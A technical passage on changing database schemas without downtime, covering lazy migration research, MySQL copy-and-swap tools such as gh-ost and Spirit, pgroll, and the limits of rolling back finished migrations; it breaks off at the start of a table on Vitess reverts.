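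TiDB, PingCAP's database, treats the backfill as a separate state. PingCAP's *Best Practices for DDL Execution in TiDB* gives the sequence for an index as absent, delete only, write only, write reorg (the backfill) and public. A long transaction can break the rule about neighbouring versions if it starts before the change and commits when the index is already write-only. PingCAP's *Metadata Lock* describes a safeguard, on by default since version 6.5.0, that makes the schema change wait until no transaction is more than one version behind. F1 instead rejects the late write. Because TiDB delays the schema change, one forgotten open transaction can block it until someone ends the transaction.

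Tencent Cloud also cites F1 as the model for its database's transitional states, but it makes simple changes, such as adding a column, by altering only the metadata, the stored description of the table. MySQL's *Online DDL Performance and Concurrency* describes similar "instant" operations in MySQL, a widely used open-source database. For large changes, Neki, which spreads a PostgreSQL database over several servers, instead builds an altered copy of the table in the background and, according to PlanetScale's *Native DDL and managed workflows across Neki shards*, waits until the change is ready on every server.

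### Converting rows only when someone asks for them

With F1's method, nobody can use a new index or required column until the backfill is complete. Lazy migration instead switches the database to the new schema immediately and converts each row when a program first needs it.

Saur, Dumitraş and Hicks (2015), in *Evolving NoSQL Databases Without Downtime*, built such a system for Redis, a key-value store. They cite Wikipedia as an extreme case of the alternative, because it once blocked editing for about 22 hours while it converted its database for a new version of its software. Their system has to read, convert and write back an old value as one indivisible operation. Otherwise the converted old value could overwrite a newer one, as in a careless backfill.

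*BullFrog* (Bhattacherjee, Liao and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to PostgreSQL. If a program requests row 42 of a new table, BullFrog finds the old rows needed to build it, copies them across and then runs the query. Two bits for each old row record whether a copy is in progress and whether it has finished, so two queries never convert the same row. Background threads later convert the remaining rows.

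In one test, Bhattacherjee and colleagues split a customer table of 1.5 million rows in two while a simulated shop ran 450 transactions a second. Converting everything at once made requests for customer data wait about 80 seconds. Their BullFrog system caused no visible drop in throughput. A third method copied the data in the background and wrote each change to both structures, much as in expand and contract. Its throughput fell steadily as more rows were copied, because each change to a copied row needed two writes. At 700 transactions a second, the most the machine could handle, BullFrog slowed as well.

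Lazy migration is faster, but it delays checks on existing data and makes the change harder to reverse. If a new constraint forbids duplicates and the table contains some, PostgreSQL normally rejects the change immediately. A purely lazy system finds the duplicates only after the new schema is live. BullFrog can check the whole table first, which removes much of the benefit, or warn that some rows may fail to convert. When a change is incompatible with the old program, such as the name split, BullFrog rejects all requests that use the old schema. Every copy of the program then has to switch together, which rules out a rolling deployment. Reinstalling the old version would not work either, because new data exists only in the new structure. The prototype could not yet restore its record of converted rows after a crash, and its repository, umd-dslam's *BullFrog*, describes it as unsuitable for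 production.

*SLSM* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted lazy migration to a three-server CockroachDB cluster. It keeps each converted row on the same server as the original and combines the conversion with the user's query, so the servers exchange fewer messages. CockroachDB's built-in method took about 60 seconds to make the test change, with erratic response times throughout. SLSM took longer but caused no noticeable disruption. For requests that touched the new tables, its response times were about 40 percent lower than those of a version of BullFrog for CockroachDB, but the difference over whole transactions was small.

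### Schema change as an ordinary transaction

*Online Schema Evolution is (Almost) Free for Snapshot Databases* (Hu, Wang and Zhou, 2023) describes a way to keep the full check without blocking. Snapshot databases, which include PostgreSQL, store several versions of a row and show each transaction the versions that were current when it began. Hu and colleagues store the schema as a versioned row too. Changing a column's type then becomes a transaction that writes a new version of the schema row and of every row in the table. If any value does not fit the new type, the transaction fails and the old table is unchanged.

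Running a schema change as a single transaction hardly works when it has to rewrite a whole table. The transaction takes so long that another one nearly always changes one of the same rows, and the database has to abort one of them. In the tests, almost no schema change that moved data committed. Hu and colleagues' system, Tesseract, therefore writes the converted rows to a separate structure, then reads the database's log to find the changes other transactions made in the meantime and converts those too.

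Tesseract took about ten seconds to add a column to a 100-million-row table on a 40-core machine, and throughput fell by at most about 10 percent. Locking the table instead cut throughput almost to zero for five seconds. But Tesseract needed eight processor threads for the change, compared with 30 for ordinary work, and it had trouble keeping up with new writes when fewer than five of the eight were reading the log. The prototype also ran on a single server, kept its data and log in memory, and had no SQL layer. It is therefore uncertain how much of the result would carry over to a production database.

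Tesseract changes the schema atomically, but a rolling deployment still takes hours, and Tesseract maintains only one current form of the data. For old and new programs to write side by side, the database would have to translate every write in both directions. Deshpande (2026) notes in *Living Databases* that this is possible only for a limited set of changes, such as adding a column with a default value or removing a nullable one. If a new column requires a value and has no default, old programs can still read, but the database cannot accept their new rows. Deshpande's assessment is that almost no commercial database supports schema changes in a flexible, general and transparent way.

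## How do online schema change tools alter a large table in use?

Expand and contract keeps old and new programs working, but each schema change still has to run on a live table. Adding an empty column takes a moment, but changing a column's type can mean rewriting hundreds of gigabytes while programs wait. Online schema change tools avoid most of that wait by altering a copy of the table and then replacing the original with it. The best-known tools are for MySQL.

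Suppose the `users` table is in MySQL and stores phone numbers as integers. That loses leading zeros, so the company wants to store them as text.

### When MySQL can make the change itself

MySQL has three methods of altering a table. INSTANT changes only the stored description of the table. INPLACE leaves the work to the storage engine, which sometimes rebuilds the table but usually lets programs go on writing. COPY builds a complete second table and often blocks writes until it finishes. The slides *Introducing Spirit* (2024) give timings for several changes:

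| Change | Method | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Add a column | INSTANT | 0.08 |
| Add an index | INPLACE | 8.49 |
| Lengthen a text column to 70 characters | COPY | 16.23 |
| Forbid nulls in a column | INPLACE | 18.83 |

Small differences in a command can change how MySQL alters a table. Lengthening a text column is often instant or nearly so, but here the new maximum required a larger field to record each value's length, so MySQL copied the whole table.

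Engineers can find out safely by naming the method they expect:

```sql
ALTER TABLE users ADD COLUMN nickname varchar(50), ALGORITHM=INSTANT;
```

If MySQL cannot make a requested instant change, it returns an error and leaves the table unchanged. An instant change makes a copying tool unnecessary, but it still needs a brief lock and can get stuck in the queue for that lock.

INPLACE is enough for a small table, or for a database without replicas. On a large replicated table, it causes delays. PlanetScale's *How online schema change tools work* explains that the change is online only on the primary. Each replica runs the same ALTER in sequence with other changes, so if the ALTER takes an hour, pages that read from replicas can show data an hour old. GitHub's *gh-ost* (2016) adds that operators cannot slow the change when the server is busy, and that killing it partway leads to a long rollback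 or even damages MySQL's internal records.

Changing `phone` from integer to text requires COPY, so the team needs a tool.

### Copy and swap, step by step

In outline, the tool runs these commands:

```sql
CREATE TABLE _users_new LIKE users;
ALTER TABLE _users_new MODIFY phone varchar(20);
-- Start capturing changes to users, then copy its rows in chunks.
RENAME TABLE users TO _users_old, _users_new TO users;
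DROP TABLE _users_old;
```

The ALTER is quick because the new table is empty. Copying the rows takes most of the time. Visitors keep changing `users` during the copy, so the tool has to apply each change to the new table too. When the two tables match, the tool swaps their names, a step called the cut-over.

The procedure resembles a dual write followed by a backfill, but the programs take no part in it. They keep using the name `users`, which refers to the original table before the cut-over and the new copy afterwards. Copy-and-swap therefore prevents long locks but does not make the new structure compatible with old programs. If a team used it to drop `name` too early, every running instance of the old program would fail at the cut-over, just as with an ordinary DROP COLUMN.

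### Capturing changes with triggers

The older of the two main tools, Percona's *pt-online-schema-change*, puts triggers on the original table. When a visitor changes a phone number, a trigger makes the same change in the copy within the same transaction. Either both changes commit or neither does, so the two tables cannot diverge.

Percona's tool copies rows with INSERT IGNORE, which skips a row if its key already exists in the new table. If a trigger has already written Ada's latest details there, the copier doesn't overwrite them with older ones. But skipping rows can lose data when the change adds a unique index. Suppose two users have an empty string in a column that must now be unique. The tool copies the first row and silently skips the second. Percona's tool therefore stops if it detects a new unique index, unless the operator overrides the check. Searching for duplicates beforehand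 doesn't guarantee that no rows will be lost, since someone may create a duplicate during the copying.

By default, the tool sizes each chunk to take about half a second to copy. After each chunk it checks the replicas, and if any is more than a second behind, it pauses copying until that replica catches up. If replication has stopped, the tool by default exits with an error instead of waiting. It also pauses when more than 25 queries are running at once on the primary, and aborts at 50.

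Pausing stops the copying but not the triggers, which have to keep running so that the copy doesn't miss changes. GitHub used this tool for years and found that the triggers could bring down a busy primary even while the copying was paused. They also competed for locks on the second table, at times making a table or the whole database inaccessible. Removing the triggers at the end could stall a busy table for several seconds to a minute.

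### Reading the replication log instead

GitHub built gh-ost to work without triggers. MySQL keeps a binary log, a record of changes used to update replicas. According to GitHub's *gh-ost*, the tool reads this log and applies the changes to the copy, which GitHub calls the ghost table. By default it reads the log from a replica and writes to the primary.

A visitor's transaction now changes only `users`, and gh-ost updates the ghost table a little later. It makes all its writes to that table one after another, through a single connection. When gh-ost pauses, it stops both copying rows and applying changes from the log, so the load on the primary returns almost to normal. The log keeps the changes until gh-ost resumes. Operators can pause the migration by creating a file, and they can change the limits on load and replica lag while it runs.

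Moving this work out of the database has drawbacks. Rows from the log travel over the network to gh-ost and back, so it causes more traffic than its rivals, as GitHub's *The fine print* acknowledges. Its single stream of writes can also fall behind on a busy table. Block's *Spirit*, a newer tool based on the same idea, uses several threads for both copying and applying changes. In Block's test on a million-row table, gh-ost took 29 seconds when the table was idle and more than 2 minutes 50 seconds under constant load. Spirit took 11 seconds when the table was idle and 15 to 18 seconds under load. Block describes the loaded test as close to a worst case for gh-ost, which prioritizes changes from the log over copying.

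Spirit also differs in that it records only the keys of changed rows, then periodically copies the current version of each row from the original table. If a row changes ten times between rounds, Spirit copies it once. Before the cut-over, it compares checksums of the two tables and stops if they differ.

GitHub tests gh-ost on replicas that serve no visitors. In 2016 it ran these tests continuously for every production table, however large, using an ALTER that rebuilt the table without changing its structure. After each rebuild, GitHub stopped replication and compared checksums of the original table and the copy. It completed thousands of these tests before it first used gh-ost on a primary.

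### Foreign keys

A foreign key constraint ties rows in one table to rows in another. For example, every row in `orders` might have to refer to an existing row in `users`. MySQL links the constraint to the table itself, not its name, as *The problem with MySQL foreign key constraints in Online Schema Changes* explains. When the tool renames `users` to `_users_old`, the foreign key in `orders` still refers to the renamed table. New orders would then have to refer to users in a table that no longer receives updates.

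Percona's tool can repair this in two ways. After the swap, `rebuild_constraints` drops the foreign key in `orders` and recreates it to point at the new `users`, which can take a long time if `orders` is large. The `drop_swap` method instead turns off foreign-key checks, drops the original table and renames the copy. Queries fail briefly between the drop and the rename because no `users` table exists. If the rename fails, Percona warns, "it is too late to abort", because the original is gone. The automatic setting can choose `drop_swap`, so Percona's *Don't Auto pt-online-schema-change for Tables With Foreign Keys* recommends setting `rebuild_constraints` explicitly and using version 3.3.1 or later.

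Spirit does not support tables with foreign keys, and GitHub lists the same limitation for gh-ost. The team can use Percona's tool, or remove the constraint until the schema change is done and accept that the database won't check new orders against it.

### How the cut-over becomes atomic

With triggers, the two tables already match when copying ends, so a single RENAME can swap both names at once, and no program finds `users` missing. But the RENAME can cause a lock queue, so Percona's tool limits each wait to 60 seconds by default and tries up to ten times. Before the RENAME, it also gathers statistics on the new table. Without them, MySQL may spend about ten seconds reading whole tables instead of using their indexes, which can cause an outage on a busy server.

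With gh-ost, the ghost table always lags slightly behind. The tool has to block writes to `users`, apply the last changes from the log and swap the tables before anyone can write again. When GitHub developed gh-ost, a MySQL session that had locked a table could not also rename it. *Solving the non-atomic table swap, Take III* (2016) sets out the solution, which uses two connections and an empty placeholder table:

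| Step | Connection A | Connection B | Visitors' queries on `users` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creates an empty table called `users_old` | | Run normally |
| 2 | Locks `users` and `users_old` | | Wait |
| 3 | Holds the locks while gh-ost applies the last changes | | Wait |
| 4 | | Sends the RENAME, which waits for A's locks | Wait |
| 5 | Checks that the RENAME is waiting, then drops `users_old` | | Wait |
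| 6 | Releases the locks | The RENAME runs first | Run on the new table |

The placeholder prevents lost writes if connection A fails before step 5. When that happens, MySQL releases the connection's locks, and visitors can write to the original table again. The ghost table doesn't have those writes, so a swap could lose them. The RENAME fails because the placeholder already uses the name `users_old`, so the original table stays in place and gh-ost can try again later.

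The method relies on MySQL running the waiting RENAME before any waiting write. Vitess (2022) reports that some users found cases where this order could fail. GitHub's *Releases* lists a fix in gh-ost 1.1.8 that confirms connection B holds the right lock, to prevent a rare race condition that could lose data.

Vitess, a system that spreads MySQL over many servers, can hold queries back during the cut-over because they normally pass through its own proxy. It holds new queries for up to ten seconds, waits another 100 milliseconds for earlier ones to finish, and renames the original table so that nothing can write to it. It then applies the remaining changes, gives the copy the original's name and releases the queries, usually after two or three seconds in all. If the process crashes halfway, the next process uses a record of the intended rename to put the original table back. Facebook's early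 tool also renamed in two steps but did not hold queries back, so programs briefly got errors about a missing table.

### What it costs to stop

| Stage | pt-online-schema-change | gh-ost |
|---|---|---|
| Creating and altering the empty copy | Free: drop the copy | Free: drop the copy |
| Copying rows | Costly: the triggers keep adding load during a pause, and removing them can stall the table | Pausing is free; giving up wastes the copying |
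| Waiting to swap | Costly, because the triggers are still running | Free: gh-ost keeps the copy current until an operator approves the swap |
| Swapping the names | Free until the RENAME runs, then impossible | Free until the RENAME runs, then impossible |
| Dropping the old table | Impossible once it has run | Impossible once it has run |

With `drop_swap`, Percona's tool passes the point of no return earlier, when it drops the original table.

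Abandoning a migration during the copy doesn't harm the data in `users`, but it can waste days of work. Percona's tool can resume an interrupted copy only if it was recording its progress and left the new table and triggers in place. gh-ost can resume only if the operator turned on checkpoints and the server still has the log entries written since the last checkpoint. An operator who abandons a trigger-based migration has to drop the triggers before dropping the new table. Otherwise, each write to `users` fires a trigger that refers to a missing table, and the write fails.

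Percona's tool drops the old table by default once the swap succeeds. Both tools have options that can let the operator return to the old table after the cut-over, but only if they are chosen in advance.

### A 600 GB table on a 1 TB volume

Every method that copies the table needs enough disk space for both the original and the copy. In *The AI-Native SDLC Playbook Stops at the Database*, Mashraki describes a hypothetical shop with a 600 GB `orders` table on a 1 TB volume. The shop wants to add "on_hold" between "paid" and "shipped" in the table's `status` column, which is an ENUM, a type that allows only values from a fixed list.

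MySQL stores each ENUM value as a position in the list. Inserting a value in the middle moves "shipped" from position 3 to position 4, so MySQL has to rewrite every row that contains it or a later value. It falls back to COPY without warning and blocks writes. The calculation is simple:

> 600 GB (original) + 600 GB (copy) = 1,200 GB, but the volume holds 1,000 GB.

Even if the rest of the volume is empty, it fills up when the copy reaches 400 GB, two thirds of the way through. In Mashraki's account, this happens after an hour. The ALTER then fails, and the server stops accepting writes because it has no disk space left.

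An online tool would avoid the block on writes at the start but run into the same limit. Hack MySQL's *The Future of MySQL Schema Change* estimates "maybe a week or so" for a 1 TB table with either of the two older tools. Block reports that Spirit changed a 10 TiB table in about 65 and a half hours, including six hours for the checksum, although the table was idle and Spirit used eight threads. Scaling these figures down to 600 GB gives:

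| Method | Time for the whole change | Time until the disk is full |
|---|---|---|
| MySQL's COPY, at Mashraki's speed | 1.5 hours | 1 hour |
| pt-online-schema-change or gh-ost | About 4 days | Just under 3 days |
| Spirit | About 3.6 hours | About 2.2 hours |

These are rough estimates, since speed depends on the indexes, the hardware and the other work on the server. The disk might also fill sooner, because the online tools insert rows with ordinary commands that MySQL also records in the binary log, which is often on the same volume. The team would need at least 1.2 TB plus space for logs and new orders. Throttling only delays the failure, because a slower copy takes up the same amount of space.

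Adding "on_hold" to the end of the list would have been instant, but the shop would have had to rewrite any query that relies on the order of the values, such as one that looks for every status before "shipped".

Expand and contract also needs far less space here. If an average order takes 300 bytes, the table has about two billion rows. A second status column needs one byte per row, or roughly 2 GB in total, plus some overhead. The team can add that column instantly and backfill it in batches without copying the table.

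### GitHub's outage at the final rename

On 27 November 2021, GitHub was finishing a schema migration on a large MySQL table. According to GitHub (2021), such migrations often take weeks, and the last step renames the updated table into place. During this rename, many of the replicas that serve reads deadlocked and went into crash recovery. The remaining replicas took over their traffic, and soon too few were working to handle requests. The incident began at 20:40 UTC, lasted 2 hours and 50 minutes, and affected core services, including Git operations, pull requests and GitHub Actions.

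Engineers moved healthy internal replicas into production, but that did not add enough capacity. Some of the broken replicas recovered briefly, then crashed again under load. GitHub prioritized data integrity over availability and took traffic off the broken replicas until they had processed the rename. Writes worked throughout, and GitHub found no corrupted data.

A tool can spread the copying over weeks and pause it whenever replicas fall behind, but the rename has to run as a single operation. All the replicas receive it through the log and, if none is lagging, apply it at about the same time. A fault in the rename can therefore disable many servers at once, even after weeks of copying without a problem. GitHub tested gh-ost in 2016 on replicas that served no traffic, and tests of that kind could easily miss a failure that appears only under load.

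GitHub paused its schema migrations while it investigated. It also planned to keep more spare capacity and to split its databases into more parts, so that engineers could try a migration on one part first. The company's report doesn't give a root cause or name the migration tool, and a single outage isn't enough to tell how often renames fail. But the outage does show that much of a migration's risk can be in one step, even when every earlier step is easy to stop.

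### How pgroll serves two schemas at once

A copy-and-swap tool switches all programs to the new table at the same moment. But during a rolling deployment, old copies of the program may still treat `phone` as a number. Xata's *pgroll*, a tool for PostgreSQL, keeps both versions of the schema available until every program has moved to the new one.

It does this with views. A view is a stored query that programs can use like a table. As Xata's *Introducing pgroll* describes, both versions of the schema are sets of views over the same physical tables. In simplified form, the phone number change would produce these two:

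```sql
CREATE VIEW before_change.users AS
  SELECT id, phone FROM public.users;
CREATE VIEW after_change.users AS
  SELECT id, phone_text AS phone FROM public.users;
```

`before_change` and `after_change` are schemas in PostgreSQL's narrower sense of namespaces inside one database. Willison's *pgroll* explains that each program selects one through the `search_path` connection setting. Old and new programs use the same names, `users` and `phone`, in their queries but read different columns.

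Triggers keep the two columns in sync. The engineer supplies one SQL expression that converts an old value to a new one and another that converts it back. When an old program saves 2079460000, the trigger also stores it as text. When a new program saves "02079460000", the second expression converts it to a number for old programs, without the leading zero. The conversion can't restore information that one of the two types can't store.

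The command that starts a pgroll migration adds the new column, the triggers and the views, then backfills the existing rows in batches. The team deploys the new program and, once no copies of the old one remain, runs a second command that removes the old column and its view. Until then, the team can cancel the migration because the old version of the schema is still in place, though canceling loses any detail that exists only in the new column. After the second command, the team can no longer simply cancel.

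pgroll adds a column to the existing table, so it needs no table-wide cut-over. Programs switch to the new schema one at a time as the team deploys them. Disk space can still be a problem, because PostgreSQL writes a new version of each row that the backfill changes and doesn't immediately reuse the space taken by the old versions.

### Which tools are in use in 2026?

Engineers still maintain all four tools. Percona (2025) released version 3.7.1 of the toolkit containing pt-online-schema-change in December 2025, and in 2026 a developer confirmed in the forum thread *When will Percona Toolkit 3.7.2 be available?* that the next version was in development. Percona also recommends the tool for changing columns and indexes before an upgrade to MySQL 9.7. GitHub has added support for MySQL 8.4, triggers and resumable copying to gh-ost, which had reached version 1.1.10 by July 2026. Block has released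 further versions of Spirit since version 0.10.0 (Block's *spirit*, 2025). Neon updated *Zero downtime schema migrations with pgroll* in September 2026, and Xata's *Schema changes* describes pgroll as part of Xata's database service.

Their stated limits suggest the following choices:

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| MySQL can make the change instantly | An ordinary ALTER with `ALGORITHM=INSTANT` and a short lock timeout |
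| Large MySQL table, visitors read from replicas | gh-ost |
| Very large table on MySQL 8.0 or later, replicas may lag by more than ten seconds | Spirit |
| MySQL table with foreign keys | pt-online-schema-change with `rebuild_constraints` |
| PostgreSQL, with old and new programs that need different schemas | pgroll |

Spirit always tries an instant change first, whereas gh-ost does so only if the operator asks for it. Cash App's *Introducing Spirit* calls the tool a workaround for a MySQL limitation. Its developers look forward to not needing it once MySQL can make every schema change either instantly or in place without blocking replicas.

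PostgreSQL 19, released in November, has a built-in form of copy-and-swap called `REPACK (CONCURRENTLY)` (PostgreSQL, 2026). It rebuilds a table to reclaim wasted space while programs continue to read and write to it. *Waiting for PostgreSQL 19* (depesz, 2026) shows that the command copies the table, collects later changes from the database's log, applies them to the copy and swaps the underlying files, much as gh-ost swaps tables. It does not change column types, so a team that wants to turn phone numbers into text without a long lock still needs expand and contract.

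## What can be undone after a migration has run?

Prisma's *Rollbacks and recovery* distinguishes migrations that fail partway from those that finish but turn out to be mistakes. After a failure, engineers fix the cause and run the migration again. On PostgreSQL, a failed migration usually leaves nothing behind, because the transaction cancels all its commands together. A finished migration is harder to repair, since programs may have been writing to the new structure for hours. Engineers call the repair a "rollback", but they use that word for four different things.

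### Four repairs with one name

Running a migration's exact inverse returns the database to its earlier state without losing data. Renaming a column back is an exact inverse, and so is dropping a new column that nobody has written to. Compensation offsets a change without restoring exactly what was there, as when a team recreates a dropped column and fills it with values calculated from other columns. Restoring a backup replaces the whole database with an earlier copy. Fixing forward leaves the change in place and corrects whatever it broke, with another migration or a new version of the program.

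In the `users` table example, the team deploys the final version of the program, which no longer writes `name`, and the last older copy stops at noon on Monday. The team drops the column at noon on Tuesday. At 3 p.m., it learns that the company's invoicing program still reads `name` and has been failing since noon. The table has ten million users, and visitors add or change 20 names a minute, as in the earlier backfill example. We assume 14 of those are sign-ups and 6 are changes by existing users.

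| Repair | What the team does at three | Cost | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Has none: ADD COLUMN creates an empty `name` | Milliseconds | Every old value |
| Compensation | Adds `name` and fills it by joining the new columns | About 17 minutes of batches | The original text wherever the join differs from it |
| Restoring the noon backup | Closes the site and loads the backup | Downtime, possibly hours | 2,520 sign-ups, 1,080 name changes and everything else written since noon |
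| Fixing forward | Changes the invoicing program to read the new columns | Invoices keep failing until the new version is ready | Nothing more, but `name` stays gone |

Here the team would probably fix forward, since one program needs one new query. If the team also needs the old text, it can load the backup onto a spare server and copy only the `name` column into the live table. Nothing wrote to `name` after Monday noon, so any backup made between then and the drop contains the column's final values.

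All of this depends on a working backup. Mashraki recalls GitLab's 2017 outage, when an engineer ran a command meant for the secondary database on the primary. GitLab then discovered that none of its five backup methods had worked.

### Where the last reversible step lies

In this example, the problem starts a day before the DROP. By noon on Tuesday, about 20,000 people have signed up since the program stopped writing `name`, and their names exist only in the new columns. Up to 8,600 existing users have changed their names, so their values in `name` are outdated. Operators therefore can't go straight back to the dual-write version, because it reads `name`.

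While both structures exist, the team can repair this. It first reinstalls the new-read version, which writes all three columns, so that no more names go missing. Then it runs the backfill in reverse:

```sql
UPDATE users
SET name = rtrim(concat_ws(' ', first_name, last_name))
WHERE id BETWEEN 1 AND 5000
  AND name IS DISTINCT FROM
      rtrim(concat_ws(' ', first_name, last_name));
```

`concat_ws` joins the two values with a space, and `rtrim` removes the trailing space that a single-word name such as "Plato" would otherwise get. The statement changes fewer than 29,000 of the table's ten million rows. Each changed row gets the value that the new-read version would have written, so the team can then reinstall the dual-write version as if the program had never stopped writing the column.

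The condition in the last two lines selects only the right rows because the simple splitting rule keeps every word of a name. If the team had used a better rule that stores "Dr Grace Hopper" as "Grace" and "Hopper", the joined first and last names would differ from `name` even though nobody had changed the row, and the reverse backfill would remove "Dr" from `name`. The team would then have to limit the backfill to rows changed since Monday noon, which it can do only if the table records when each row last changed.

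The last reversible step is therefore step 5, in which the program stops writing `name`. Step 6, the DROP, deletes the only copy of anything the new columns don't contain, such as Hopper's title.

Barnett describes expand and contract as a way to roll back at any step without losing data, but this is true of step 5 only with a reverse backfill, and of step 6 only if the new structure contains everything the old one did. The new structure very nearly does in Barnett's example, which copies a count of GitHub stars unchanged from one table to another, so the team could rebuild the old table even after deleting it. Rebuilding the old structure is rarely possible after a split or a conversion.

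Huizer states the condition more carefully in *Shared-Database Blue-Green Deployments in Practice*. In a blue-green deployment, operators run complete sets of the old and new programs and move visitors from one to the other. Huizer writes that they can send visitors back "provided the old column is still being maintained correctly". By that condition, a quick return to the old program stopped being possible at noon on Monday, when the program stopped writing `name`.

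Undoing step 1 can also lose data. It means dropping `first_name` and `last_name`, which is safe as long as they contain only what a program worked out from `name`. Once the new-read version shows visitors two boxes, people choose how their name is divided. `name` cannot store that division, so dropping the two columns would lose it.

### Why "Mary Ann Smith" has no certain inverse

Let *s* be the rule that splits a name at its first space, and *j* the rule that joins two values with a space. Then:

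> *j*(*s*("Mary Ann Smith")) = "Mary Ann Smith"
>
> *s*(*j*("Mary Ann", "Smith")) = ("Mary", "Ann Smith")

Splitting a combined name can't reliably recover the original pair, because ("Mary Ann", "Smith") and ("Mary", "Ann Smith") both become "Mary Ann Smith". A list of common first names would help recover the first pair, but it would wrongly split the name of someone whose surname is Ann Smith.

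Tests easily miss this because the obvious test value, "Ada Lovelace", survives both round trips. A test of a reverse script needs at least one row written through the new structure and containing data the old structure can't represent.

### What frameworks require

Many web frameworks expect each migration to have a reverse. Ruby on Rails works out the reverse of common schema changes itself, and for others developers can write both directions in a `reversible` block. Rails' *Active Record Migrations* gives an example that changes a price column from integer to text, with a reverse that changes it back. If someone enters a price of "19.99" in between, no integer matches it, so a reverse that looked complete when it was written can no longer preserve all the data.

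According to the Ruby on Rails documentation, a migration that destroys data should raise an `IrreversibleMigration` error in its `down` method, the part that runs when the migration is reversed. An attempted rollback then stops with an explanation. RuboCop, a program that checks Ruby code, has a rule that flags migrations Rails could not reverse. For example, a migration that removes the columns `name` and `email` fails the check if it gives only their names, but passes if it also specifies that they hold strings. The rule covers only the schema, because Rails can use the type to recreate the columns but cannot restore the data in them.

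The documentation for Django, a Python framework, distinguishes more clearly between what can and can't be undone. According to Django's *Migration Operations*, removing a field is reversible "apart from any data loss, which is irreversible", but only if the field accepts nulls or has a default value. Otherwise Django would have nothing to put in the existing rows. Django treats custom SQL and Python code as irreversible unless the migration's author supplies reverse code. That code can be a "noop", which does nothing but lets Django step back past the migration.

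In Django's example of a reversible data migration, the forward code adds two countries and the reverse code deletes every row with the same names and codes. If someone had already entered "USA" with the code "us", the reverse code would delete that row too. Reverse code is meant to be an inverse that restores the earlier data, but this example only compensates for the forward change and can delete data that was there before.

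GitLab has the strictest rule of these projects. Its *Migration Style Guide* requires every migration to be reversible and to include a comment on how the author tested its reversibility. GitLab's automated tests also run the `down` methods, because each migration test starts by rolling the database back to the version before that migration. If a migration destroys data, the author still writes a `down` method, but it contains only a comment explaining why the data can't be restored.

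Yet GitLab does not use these `down` methods to repair its own production databases. It fixes forward instead, and it advises customers who run their own copy of GitLab to restore the backup they made before upgrading. The methods are used mainly by developers, for instance when they switch between code branches and need their local database to match.

### Are down migrations worth writing?

Atlas (2024), the maker of a migration tool, argues that down migrations do more harm than good because engineers count on them and they fail when needed. Engineers write a down migration in advance, assuming the main migration will succeed. If the main migration is supposed to add two columns but stops after one, the down migration also fails because it tries to drop a column that doesn't exist. Redgate gives a similar warning about undo scripts in its tool, Flyway. A migration of ten statements might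 fail at the first or the seventh, but the undo script is written to reverse all ten. This problem mainly affects databases such as MySQL that cannot run a whole migration as one transaction.

Atlas' second objection, that reversing an additive change is itself destructive, applies to every database. In the `users` example, the down migration for step 1 drops `first_name` and `last_name`. An hour after step 1 it would delete two empty columns, but after Monday noon it would delete the only copy of 20,000 names, even though the file and its test result have not changed.

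The third objection is that an automatic deployment system normally rolls back by installing an earlier release, which predates the migration and so doesn't contain its down file. Somebody has to find the file and run it by hand.

Atlas' evidence that teams rarely use down migrations is informal. The article's author had worked on projects with thousands of them and never ran one in a real environment. The company interviewed many engineers and found only one team that routinely ran them in production, and that team was unhappy with the results. Atlas sells an alternative, so its account deserves some caution, but OpenStack, a large open-source cloud project with no such product to sell, reached much the same view. OpenStack's *No More Downward SQL Schema Migrations* sets out the project's decision to reject any attempt to move to a lower schema version. Its developers found that many migrations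 rewrote data in ways that were hard to reverse, that the downgrades had little testing, and that nobody was asking for them. They recommend restoring a known-good copy of the database instead.

JDriven's *Flyway the Right Way* (2026) argues for keeping down migrations because restoring a backup is cumbersome and slow, while an undo script is lightweight. JDriven's rules also address part of the criticism of down migrations. Scripts use `IF EXISTS` so that they work on a half-finished migration. Upgrade scripts must rename old structures rather than delete them, and the deletion comes later. These rules don't protect data in a new column, which the undo script would still have to remove or rename.

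Atlas itself partly changed its position in 2024, when it added a `migrate down` command after users kept asking how to reset a development or test database. The command works out the reversal from the database's current state, so it can handle a half-finished migration. It checks that a table or column is empty before dropping it. On PostgreSQL it runs the whole reversal in one transaction where it can. On MySQL it reverses one statement at a time and records its progress, so that it can continue after a failure. In the `users` example, the check for empty columns would block the command from step 2 onwards, because `first_name` contains data by then. This protects the names, but it limits the command in production to reversing additive changes whose new tables or columns have hardly been used.

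Prisma has no down files. To undo a migration, an engineer uses the tool to plan a new one back to the earlier schema. The planning command requires explicit consent before it writes a step that drops a column, but the command that runs the migration does not. Prisma therefore advises engineers to read the SQL first and to copy any data they need into another table before the drop. Both migrations stay in the project's history. For Flyway, by contrast, Redgate tells teams to undo a faulty script in every environment where it has run, and to delete the script afterward because it would otherwise run again.

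Down migrations seem worth having on a developer's machine, where nobody minds losing the data, and in production for the few minutes after an additive change. Otherwise, it is safer to keep the old program working with the new schema, so that operators can go back to it without touching the database. GitLab's *Development Considerations and Caveats* tells developers to assume that someone could reverse any deployment, since the engineers on call probably can't see all the effects of doing so. When developers change the format of stored data such as login tokens, they first deploy code that accepts both formats, then deploy code that writes the new one in a later release.

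### How Vitess and PlanetScale revert a finished change

A copy-and-swap tool has an advantage in undoing a migration because it still has a complete copy of the original table at the cut-over. Most of these tools let that copy go out of date and then drop it, but Vitess can keep it current.

In *Behind the scenes*, Guevara and Noach explain how PlanetScale uses the method, taking as their example a migration that drops the `title` column from a table of users. At the cut-over, while writes are blocked, Vitess records the exact position in MySQL's log. At that moment the two tables match, apart from `title`. Vitess then copies in the opposite direction, applying each new change on the live table to the old one. When an engineer presses "Revert changes", the tables swap places again. This restores the column and its values, and keeps the users who signed up in the meantime. One of those users,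 Savannah, has no title because the column didn't exist when she joined.

Vitess' *Revertible migrations* describes a version that waits until someone requests the revert. Vitess then starts from the noted position and catches up on the changes since the cut-over. Either way, it never copies the table a second time, so a revert takes far less work than the original migration. A revert is itself a migration, so engineers can revert it too.

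Engineers have only a short time to revert a migration. Vitess keeps the old table for 24 hours by default, and its *Managed, Online Schema Changes* describes a setting that changes this period. PlanetScale's customers have 30 minutes, according to its *Deploy requests*. During that time, the service holds back the table in which a framework records its finished migrations, so that the record is still correct if someone reverts. Engineers can revert only the latest successful migration on any one table. Changes that use MySQL's instant method can't be reverted on PlanetScale, because they leave no old table behind.

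Whether a revert succeeds also depends on what people have written since:

| Migration | Written before the revert | Result of the revert |
|---|---|---|
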